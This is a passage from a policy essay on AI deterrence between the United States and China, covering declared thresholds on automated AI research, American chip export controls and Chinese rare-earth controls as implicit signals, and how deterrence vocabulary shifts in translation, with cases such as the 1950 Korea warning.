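A government could also avoid binding itself by writing a threshold that applies only to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

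Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a rule that allows some states nuclear weapons and forbids them to others can last. But the states that agreed to go without them got a protected right to civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many members also had an ally with nuclear weapons or had never planned to build their own.

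India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. China attacked the treaty for years as a tool of the superpowers and joined only in 1992, as one of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. An American AI threshold that applied only to rivals would give China a lower status than the United States, which the nuclear treaty never did. The Chinese government already rejects calls to slow AI development as an American attempt to secure technological dominance, according to Leia Wang, a scholar quoted by CBS News.

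If Washington also set a cut-off date, and let countries that had automated their AI research before 2028 continue, China would have a reason to rush to automate its own before then. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not create this incentive, because its cut-off date had already passed when it opened for signature in 1968.

### Whether a government can answer for its laboratories

Governments ran the nuclear and biological weapons programmes described above, but private companies run the leading American AI projects. Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company. But the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states.

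Some treaties go further and require governments to control what private parties do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing the weapons. Congress did not make this a crime for private individuals until 1990, 15 years after the convention came into force. An American promise about AI laboratories would probably need a similar law. The September accord with AI companies is voluntary, and Amodei was still asking Congress for rules two months later.

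Without a law, Washington would have to rely on what companies choose to do. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can confirm the delay, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A Chinese official would have the same objections and less reason to trust the company.

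A company can also keep to a limit on one model by shifting work to others. In August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most advanced model, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, its training experiments used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models and 17.2% more for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. If Washington promised to restrain one kind of AI research, companies could shift most of the freed computing power to a kind the promise didn't cover.

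Outside evaluators could make a promise easier to believe, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Beijing might see little of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

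Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the reader were a rival government, because a Chinese laboratory might learn how to reach the threshold from the same records that could prove an American laboratory was below it.

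### Credibility or silence

A threat can be more believable if the state making it must give something up by obeying the same threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 20 points if its rival believes a declared threshold. A government that wants its own laboratories to cross that threshold would lose 50 points by holding them back, while one that already intends to keep people in charge of AI research would lose only 5. If declaring the threshold means obeying it, only the second kind of government gains overall, so the rival can infer from a declaration which kind it faces. If the government can exempt itself, both kinds can declare the threshold without losing anything, and the rival learns nothing.

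A declared threshold binds the state that declares it only if the rival can see whether that state is complying. China gave its no-first-use pledge some visible support by storing its warheads apart from its missiles. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet officials who ran the rival programme were not convinced that the United States had really stopped.

A government has good reasons not to declare a threshold. It may not know how AI research will develop, and a threshold that looks harmless today could soon cover most of its industry. Restraint can also put a country at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't share it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's argument that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, and the same could happen to a country. A government that stays silent can also claim later that its own automated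 research is safe because it has better safeguards.

A conditional promise would avoid some of this. Washington could declare that it would keep people in charge of AI research at home as long as China did the same, and reserve the right to act if China stopped. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by CBS News, suggests a looser approach in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. His version contains no threat, so it would bind each government without deterring the other.

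Of the three sample thresholds, research without human direction is the only one Washington could plausibly declare in December 2026 while claiming that American companies complied. It should declare this threshold only if it is prepared to hold those companies to it. Otherwise, silence is better than declaring the threshold and exempting them, which would give China a grievance and no information about American intentions. Waiting is also risky, because once an American company crosses the threshold, Washington could no longer declare it without exempting that company or ordering it to stop.

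## Export controls and sanctions as implicit declarations

A government that has not stated an AI threshold may still make an implicit declaration, which is an action that leads a rival to think it has one. The United States has never told China how capable it would allow a Chinese AI project to become, but since October 2022 it has published exact figures that define which chips need a licence for export to China. A Chinese planner could reasonably take those figures as a clue to what Washington fears, and perhaps to what it would attack.

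### Denial, punishment and signalling

Denial prevents a rival from getting a technology, and it works even if the rival doesn't know why the shipments stopped. Punishment harms a rival for something it has done, which gives it a reason to change course only if the punishment can end. Signalling shows a rival what the other state cares about, so it fails if the rival draws the wrong conclusion.

A single export control can deny a rival technology, punish it and warn other states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off much of its supply of chips. That September, Sullivan (2022) claimed in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could "impose costs on adversaries".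 The ban denied Russia parts for its weapons and punished it for the invasion. China could also take it as a warning about the consequences of attacking Taiwan, whether or not Washington intended one.

Sanctions on named organisations are closer to punishment than countrywide export bans are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) mentions four Chinese organisations that BIS had linked in 2015 to supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. Those organisations know what they are accused of. When a type of chip is banned from sale to a whole country, no particular organisation is accused, so the rival has to work out what provoked the ban.

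### What would make a control a threshold

A rival can learn a threshold from an export control only if the control has a technical cutoff that stays the same long enough for laboratories to plan around it. The government also has to give a security reason that connects the cutoff to something it wants to prevent, or the rival may mistake the control for ordinary protectionism. It has to set a condition for relief, which serves as an assurance by showing the rival what it would gain from restraint. Finally, it has to enforce the control consistently, because the rival learns the real rule from which shipments get through.

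Even a control that met all these tests would reveal less than a declaration. A government that declares a threshold responds after a rival crosses it, whereas withholding goods under an export control is already the response. The control does not commit the government to sabotage a data centre that obtained its chips elsewhere.

### The October 2022 chip controls

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800. The data speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly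 exchange results.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and improve electronic warfare. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial, and it named no steps China could take to have the controls lifted.

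Other passages went beyond military use. BIS wrote that China's ability to make such chips at home "would be contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It also required Americans to get a licence before helping to produce advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. BIS said China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which makes the end use hard to establish. A government that accepts this argument will restrict the whole industry even if it fears only the army, so the rule alone cannot show whether the government's concern was the army or the whole industry.

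Sullivan's speech three weeks earlier had made the broader aim easier to believe. He said that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The old policy implied a rough threshold, since China could advance without objection while it stayed two generations behind. Under the new policy, any Chinese progress narrows the lead, so no level of progress is acceptable. In April 2023, Sullivan denied that the controls were a "technology blockade" and called them tailored measures, but he did not say how large a lead would be enough.

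The limit on data speed lasted about a year. To stay under it, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cut the data speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower version in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test and began requiring a licence for the A800 too. American officials saw this as closing a loophole, but Chinese buyers had kept to a published limit that BIS then changed.

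Descriptions of the next large set of rules, from December 2024, show how easily the two aims are conflated. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. Another summary, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), connects them to advanced weapons and to AI with military applications.

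### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also added a control on model weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), this applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold for this control was 10^26 training operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

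Of all the American controls, the BIS control on model weights came closest to a numerical threshold for AI itself, as opposed to the chips that run it. BIS justified it on the grounds that such models might help weapons designers and hackers. But the control governed where finished weights could go, and did not bar Chinese laboratories from training models with more than 10^26 operations.

The rule never had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry, partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed the control on model weights along with most of the rest. A Chinese official could not tell from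 this whether Washington had stopped regarding such models as dangerous or had just found the rule too unpopular.

BIS also had to explain which older rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they operated, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. In its 31 May guidance, BIS (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

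### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below the US export limits set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China anyway, citing the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government reversed its position in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that the sales were part of a deal for Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

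Taking a share of the revenue in August did not reduce whatever danger the H20 had posed in a Chinese supercomputer in April. Beijing did not treat the reversal as an assurance either. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained back doors, and officials discouraged companies from buying them.

The policy on the more powerful H200, by contrast, was written down. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case if the chip stayed below two limits. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives these as 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. TPP replaced the 2022 score and is calculated in nearly the same way, so the two are comparable, and the new limit was more than four times the old cutoff.

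The exporter had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States, and an independent laboratory there had to test the chips. According to the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury says exports also required confirmation that the chips were not for military, nuclear or missile use.

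The ban on military use supports the view that Washington fears China's army, while the volume cap fits Sullivan's aim of keeping a lead. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, also gave a commercial reason, saying in a BIS statement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance limits. The government therefore used the limits that marked an acceptable security risk to decide which chips to tax as well.

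None of the conditions concerned how a civilian laboratory organised its research. A Chinese company could have used licensed H200s to fully automate its AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, saying it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the broader aim of preventing foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security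 and foreign policy interests".

Exporters now need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips running at full power. Digitally linked data centres count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will judge applications case by case.

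The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. This is evidence that Washington does not want to hold back every part of China's digital economy, since a general attack on Chinese technology companies would probably not spare the software that earns much of their money. It also suggests that the target is AI development more than chips themselves, although lobbying by cloud companies could also explain the exemption.

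The rule's enforcement is confusing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited supplying chips for such services to Chinese companies since October 2023. On that view, companies had been crossing a threshold for three years without knowing it existed.

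### How China reads the American controls

China's options depend on whether the United States fears military use of American chips or means to hold China back. China could try to ease the military fear by keeping the chips away from its army and letting someone verify this. But if the United States means to hold it back, China could offer nothing short of ceasing to progress.

Chinese officials nearly always make the second claim. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In June 2026 Commerce Ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian accused Washington of using national security as a "pretext", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States "unreasonably suppresses"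 China's high-tech industries and called the rule economic coercion, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

Commentators in Chinese state media have taken a similar view. Lamb (2022), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN after Sullivan's speech, saw an "ideological Cold War mentality" in that year's American security strategy. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times in November 2026 that the United States was pursuing "technological containment", but that domestic pressure and struggles between departments were driving it. He thought the Commerce Department wanted to show its critics in Congress that it had not become lenient.

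These public statements do not show what Chinese leaders say in private. Beijing also has an obvious reason to prefer the claim about containment, because the claim about military use raises questions about its own army. However, the statements have been very consistent over several years, and Sullivan's own words about the lead support them.

No Chinese official in these statements treats a chip control as a warning of sabotage or attack. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry used the language of a trade dispute, promising "countermeasures" if the United States persisted and complaining that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. So far the controls seem to have convinced Beijing that Washington is hostile to China's AI industry, but not to have conveyed a particular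 red line.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own export controls, on minerals that the chip and weapons industries need. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that most observers took this as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China required licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in products from electric motors to missiles. China refines most of the world's supply of rare earths.

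The controls that China announced on 9 October 2025 went further and mentioned AI directly. The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 61 extended licensing to some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The ministry would review applications case by case if the buyer wanted the materials to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, or to develop AI with potential military uses. It would normally reject applications from foreign militaries. The ministry said it imposed the controls because some organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and harmed China's security.

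The limits for chips are as precise as the American ones, but the ministry did not define "potential military uses". Almost any capable general-purpose model has such uses, so the clause could have covered every leading American laboratory. Chinese officials had adopted BIS's 2022 reasoning that a government may control both civilian and military uses if they are hard to separate. An American reader could have inferred from the clause that Beijing regarded American military AI as a threat, but not how much of it Beijing would tolerate.

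In practice, American leaders paid more attention to the minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had "pointed a bazooka" at the supply chains of the free world, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. They read the controls as economic coercion, much as Guo read the American ones a year later. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the controls were not a ban and that legitimate civilian buyers would get licences.

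China suspended the October controls in November 2025, before most of Announcement No. 61 was due to take effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The AI clause is therefore inactive but could return within weeks. The licensing requirement for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025, remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a blog. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium and the other minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027. However, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the separate ban on supplying American military users still applies.

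| Control | Technical cutoff | Main official reason | Condition for relief | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chips, October 2022 | 600 GB/s and a score of 4,800 | Weapons, military AI, surveillance | None for China as a whole | BIS changed the cutoff after a year |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26 operations for closed model weights | Weapons and cyberattacks | Exceptions for 18 allies and partners | None |
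| H20, April 2025 | None published; the chip was below existing limits | Use in a Chinese supercomputer | Unstated in April; later a share of revenue | Reversed after three months |
| H200, January 2026 | TPP below 21,000, memory below 6,500 GB/s | Security and American industry | Volume cap, testing, no military use | Case by case |
| US overseas data centres, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Closing a way round older rules | A licence | Too new to judge |
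| China, April 2025 | Seven named rare earths | National security | A licence | In force |
| China, October 2025 | 14 nm or 256 layers for chips; none for AI | Diversion to military users | A licence, case by case | Suspended |

### Whether controls are too noisy to signal anything

No row in the table passes every test, and bargaining explains many of the gaps. Lutnick connected the H20 to magnets. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) reports that Washington kept some tariffs suspended, including the extra 100% tariff, in return for China's pause in mineral controls. Politics inside Washington adds confusion. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it made the unusual remark that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. A Chinese analyst who tried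 to infer a military threshold from these decisions might learn only how much influence Nvidia had that month.

The objection is strong against reading any single cutoff as a threshold, but weaker against reading the record as a whole. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe the expansion of controls since 2022 as uneven but its long-term direction as "clear". Chinese companies have faced limits on advanced chips under both Biden and Trump, though the strictness of those limits has varied. A rival can reasonably conclude that Washington wants to restrict China's computing power, but can't tell from the controls how much Washington would consider too much.

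A government that will trade a control for magnets probably doesn't regard the controlled goods as a danger worth fighting over, so the controls it keeps during a truce are a better guide to its fears. China suspended its ban on mineral sales to American civilian buyers but kept the one on military users. The United States allowed sales of the H200 but kept its presumption against licensing more powerful chips, and it never dropped its license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. These controls suggest that each side worries about the other's armed forces, and that the United States also worries about the most advanced chips in any Chinese hands.

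An export control is also a more credible signal if it loses sales for the country's own companies, which in Fearon's terms is a sunk cost. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter because of US controls on its H20 chip. But the company bore that loss, not the president, so it is weaker evidence of his resolve than moving troops at public expense would be.

### A threshold that nobody meant to set

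A rival may still treat an administrative cutoff as a strategic one. If it did so with the limit of 12 million TPP, it could be badly mistaken. TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by bits per operation, so at 16 bits the limit allows 750,000 trillion operations per second. If we assume that the chips spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 10^25 in a year. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which MIRI estimates took 4 × 10^24 operations, in about five months. Reaching the diffusion rule's 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

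A Chinese analyst who used the newer figure would conclude that Washington objected to projects around the size of R1, while one who used the older figure would place the threshold at least ten times higher. Both could be wrong, because BIS wrote one figure to control rented chips and the other to control exported weights, and did not intend either as a threshold for sabotage. The first analyst might advise hiding a project that Washington would never have attacked, and the second might advise openly starting one just below 10^26, believing that the United States had accepted anything smaller.

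Export controls could also lead a rival to misread an explicit declaration. If Washington declares that it will act against AI research conducted without human direction, Beijing may infer from four years of chip rules that the real threshold is computing power. It would then prepare to defend its largest data centres, and might not check how much research its laboratories had automated.

### When restraint seems to gain nothing

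A rival that believes the economic attack has already begun may see little point in staying below a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would gain 40 points by fully automating its AI research and lose 60 if the United States sabotaged the work. It thinks the chance of sabotage is 80% if it goes ahead and 10% if it holds back. Going ahead has an expected value of −8 (40 − 48) and holding back has one of −6, so China narrowly prefers to hold back. Now suppose a new round of controls convinces China that Washington will try to cripple its AI industry in any case, and it comes to think the chance of sabotage is 30% even if it holds back. Holding back is now worth −18, so China goes ahead, although the American threat is as strong as before, because it has less confidence that restraint would protect it.

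Japan's response to the American oil embargo of 1941 is the best-known case of a state deciding it had little left to lose. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. Some historians argue that he meant to license some oil exports, but that officials below him did not release the frozen funds to pay for them. Either way, the oil stopped. The Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and Japan's leaders concluded that waiting would only make them weaker, so they attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

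Comparing chip controls to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan exaggerates the present danger. Japan had almost no oil of its own, while China makes AI chips and can train competitive models on fewer of them, as DeepSeek showed. A chip shortage slows China's laboratories, whereas the oil embargo threatened to immobilise Japan's fleet. Japan was also already at war in China, and the United States was demanding that it withdraw. But the risk from licensing does carry over to AI. Officials reviewing applications case by case can end up imposing a total ban without ever intending to issue an ultimatum, and the rival sees only that the shipments have stopped.

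Washington could lower this risk by publishing, with each new control, the conditions for relaxing it and a statement that it implies no threat against Chinese data centres. Beijing might not believe the statement, since it did not believe Sullivan when he denied that there was a blockade. The conditions would probably help more, because China could test them by meeting one and seeing whether Washington granted the licences.

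## How deterrence messages change meaning between Washington and Beijing

An American warning about AI must be translated into Chinese for China's leaders, and their reply must be translated into English. Several of the key words have no exact equivalent, including "deterrence" and, since September 2026, the name of the technology.

### Weishe and deterrence

Chinese military writers translate "deterrence" as *weishe* (威慑). The first character suggests awe-inspiring power, and the second means to frighten someone into submission. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, gives *weishe* two roles in its 2005 English edition, to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to persuade it to do what it ought to do. Schelling called the second role compellence.

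An American official who speaks of deterring China from automating its AI research usually means that China should not take a future step. A Chinese officer trained on this textbook could reasonably understand the same words as an attempt to impose America's will, with no promise to leave China's current work alone.

*Weishe* can also refer to actions an army takes during a crisis. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 training text for China's missile force, covers such actions, including publicity, higher readiness and displays of weapons. If Beijing announced that it was strengthening *weishe* against an American AI project, it might be referring to a campaign of visible pressure that had already begun.

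Specialists disagree about how much the breadth of the Chinese term *weishe* matters. Dean Cheng, an American analyst of the Chinese military, argues that "deterrence" is a misleading translation because *weishe* covers coercion as well as dissuasion. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who study Chinese nuclear strategy, focus more on China's forces and plans. They find that China built its nuclear arsenal for the fairly narrow purpose of retaliating after a nuclear attack, which suggests that a broad term in a textbook does not necessarily lead to a broad policy.

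English is not much more precise. Schelling coined "compellence" because no ordinary word had the meaning he needed, and American politicians still use "deter" for threats meant to make someone stop what they are already doing. The Chinese usage is not unique either. Lonergan cites the scholar Dima Adamsky, who sees the sharp line between threatening force and using it as a Western idea, and notes that Russia treats deterrence as a continuum.

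Translators have alternatives. China's 2019 defence white paper uses *shezhi* (慑止), roughly "deter and stop", for deterring aggression, and Taiwan's armed forces use *hezu* (嚇阻), which includes the idea of blocking. The riskiest choice would be *ezhi* (遏制). Chinese officials use it for preventing war, but it is also the word for "containment" in Xi Jinping's complaint about Western policy. An American promise to *ezhi* Chinese AI research would therefore sound like an admission that the United States is trying to contain China.

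### Strategic stability

"Strategic stability" (战略稳定, *zhanlüe wending*) translates word for word, which makes it easier to miss that American and Chinese uses of the term differ. In the narrow sense that American and Soviet negotiators developed, the term means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

In a joint statement of June 2016, China and Russia rejected a purely military definition of "strategic stability" as too narrow. They wanted the term to cover politics too, including respect for other countries' interests and non-interference in their affairs. Chinese arms control experts also use the narrow sense, so an American can't assume that a Chinese speaker means the broad one.

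Suppose Washington and Beijing both promised not to use AI in ways that undermine strategic stability. An American official might take this to rule out a system that finds hidden missile submarines. A Chinese official could agree but also count American chip controls as a violation, because they interfere with another country's development. Each government could then accuse the other of breaking the promise, even if neither had changed its interpretation of it.

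### Red lines and bottom lines

Chinese has a literal equivalent of "red line", *hongxian* (红线), but officials often use it for domestic rules that carry no threat to anyone abroad, such as the minimum area of farmland and the boundaries of protected ecosystems.

*Hongxian* (红线), "red line", often appears beside *dixian* (底线), "bottom line". A red line is typically a limit others must not cross, whereas a bottom line is the minimum the speaker will accept or the worst outcome the speaker must prepare for. In practice, the two overlap. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, uses both for AI. It calls on governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross (安全红线) and to build up the safety bottom line (安全底线). The article doesn't attach a threat or a number to either phrase.

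The second phrase repeats, almost word for word, a passage from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The English version in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* uses "safety baseline". To an American engineer, a baseline is a starting point for measurement, so the translation largely loses the idea of a minimum that must be maintained.

China's account of the Lima summit in November 2024 lists four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. An American threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project would probably cross the fourth. In the same account, China calls these red lines the most important "guardrails" of the relationship. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI two years later, he presumably did not mean that the United States would respect China's right to develop AI.

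### How Chinese warnings escalate

Beijing has its own conventions for telling foreigners how serious a warning is. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a 2013 study for the National Defense University, Paul Godwin and Alice Miller compared Chinese statements before and during several confrontations. They found that the wording grew stronger and the speakers more senior in steps, usually alongside diplomatic and military preparations.

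The same Chinese threat carries more weight from one source than from another, even if the English translation is identical. A spokesman's answer at a press conference carries less weight than a formal Foreign Ministry statement, which carries less than a statement by the Chinese government. In *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, an editorial outranks an article by an unnamed "commentator", which outranks most signed opinion pieces.

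Some Chinese warnings use nearly fixed phrases. Officials may tell a rival to "rein in the horse at the edge of the cliff" (悬崖勒马), or warn that China's forbearance has limits (忍耐是有限度的) or that China cannot sit idly by (不能坐视不理). One of the gravest is "do not say that we did not warn you" (勿谓言之不预, *wu wei yan zhi bu yu*). On 25 December 1978, a *People's Daily* editorial warned Vietnam that China's forbearance had limits, and China invaded less than two months later.

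China's warning phrases are easier to interpret after a war than before one. From 1958, China issued hundreds of numbered "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft near its coast and did not go to war over them. Russians still call an empty threat "China's final warning." In May 2019, *People's Daily* used "do not say that we did not warn you" in a commentary about rare earths, but China did not impose broad licensing on them until 2025.

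The speaker's rank and the preparations accompanying a warning are probably more useful for interpreting an AI threshold than any one phrase. American officials have no equivalent to China's hierarchy of warning phrases, and a Chinese analyst who looked for one might read too much into the difference between "unacceptable" in a press release and "grave" in a speech.

### Zhou Enlai's warning over Korea

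China used one of these formulas in its best-known failed warning. In September 1950, American-led United Nations forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. China wanted the UN forces to stop there.

On 25 September General Nie Rongzhen told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would not sit with folded hands while the Americans came up to its border. On 30 September Premier Zhou Enlai said in a public speech that the Chinese people would not supinely tolerate an invasion of their neighbour. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, Zhou summoned Panikkar and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but that it would not matter if only South Korean troops did.

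Panikkar cabled Delhi, India told Britain, and the message reached Washington within about a day. President Truman later wrote that Panikkar had often played the Chinese Communists' game and was not impartial. The United Nations was also about to vote on a resolution that would in effect authorise the advance, so the warning looked like an attempt to frighten the delegates. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told British diplomats that the warning was probably a bluff, and that China risked little because it could disown a private conversation. He saw more danger in looking hesitant than in going ahead.

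The resolution passed on 7 October, and American troops crossed the parallel in force two days later. Chinese troops began crossing into Korea on 19 October. They fought their first battles later that month, pulled back, and attacked in strength in late November, driving the UN forces south of the parallel again. The war lasted until July 1953.

The wording of Zhou's warning caused little misunderstanding. His verb, *guan* (管), can mean anything from taking an interest in something to taking charge of it, so a cautious translator could have weakened the warning. But Panikkar understood that Zhou meant military intervention. Washington also understood the distinction between American and South Korean troops. On 3 October a State Department official, U. Alexis Johnson, wrote that the warning might not be entirely a bluff and suggested sending only South Koreans across the 38th parallel.

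The indirect channel gave Washington more reason to doubt the warning. The United States had no diplomatic relations with the new government in Beijing, and American leaders distrusted Panikkar, the one man who had heard Zhou in person. Panikkar had also reported earlier in September that China was unlikely to fight. A direct message would have removed these reasons for doubt, though Acheson could still have called it a bluff.

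American leaders' prior beliefs probably mattered most. They thought that China was weak, that Moscow would decide whether China fought, and that China had missed its best chance to intervene. They had authorised operations north of the 38th parallel on 27 September, nearly a week before Zhou spoke to Panikkar, so heeding his warning would have meant reversing a decision that was already producing victories. British military chiefs saw the same reports and were more worried, which suggests that the wording of the warning was not the main problem.

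Even if Washington had fully understood China's warning, the two countries might still have fought in Korea. The political scientist Allen Whiting, writing in 1960, thought China intervened mainly because it feared for its security, so American restraint might have kept it out. The historian Chen Jian, who had access to Chinese sources that Whiting never saw, argues that Mao had wider revolutionary aims and was already inclined to fight before American troops reached the 38th parallel.

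In Korea, China combined a vague public warning with a precise private one, the same approach that looked best for a first American warning on AI. It failed then but could still work, because Washington and Beijing now have embassies and direct lines between senior officials. However, a precise private message will achieve little if the recipient has already committed itself and thinks the sender is bluffing.

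### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

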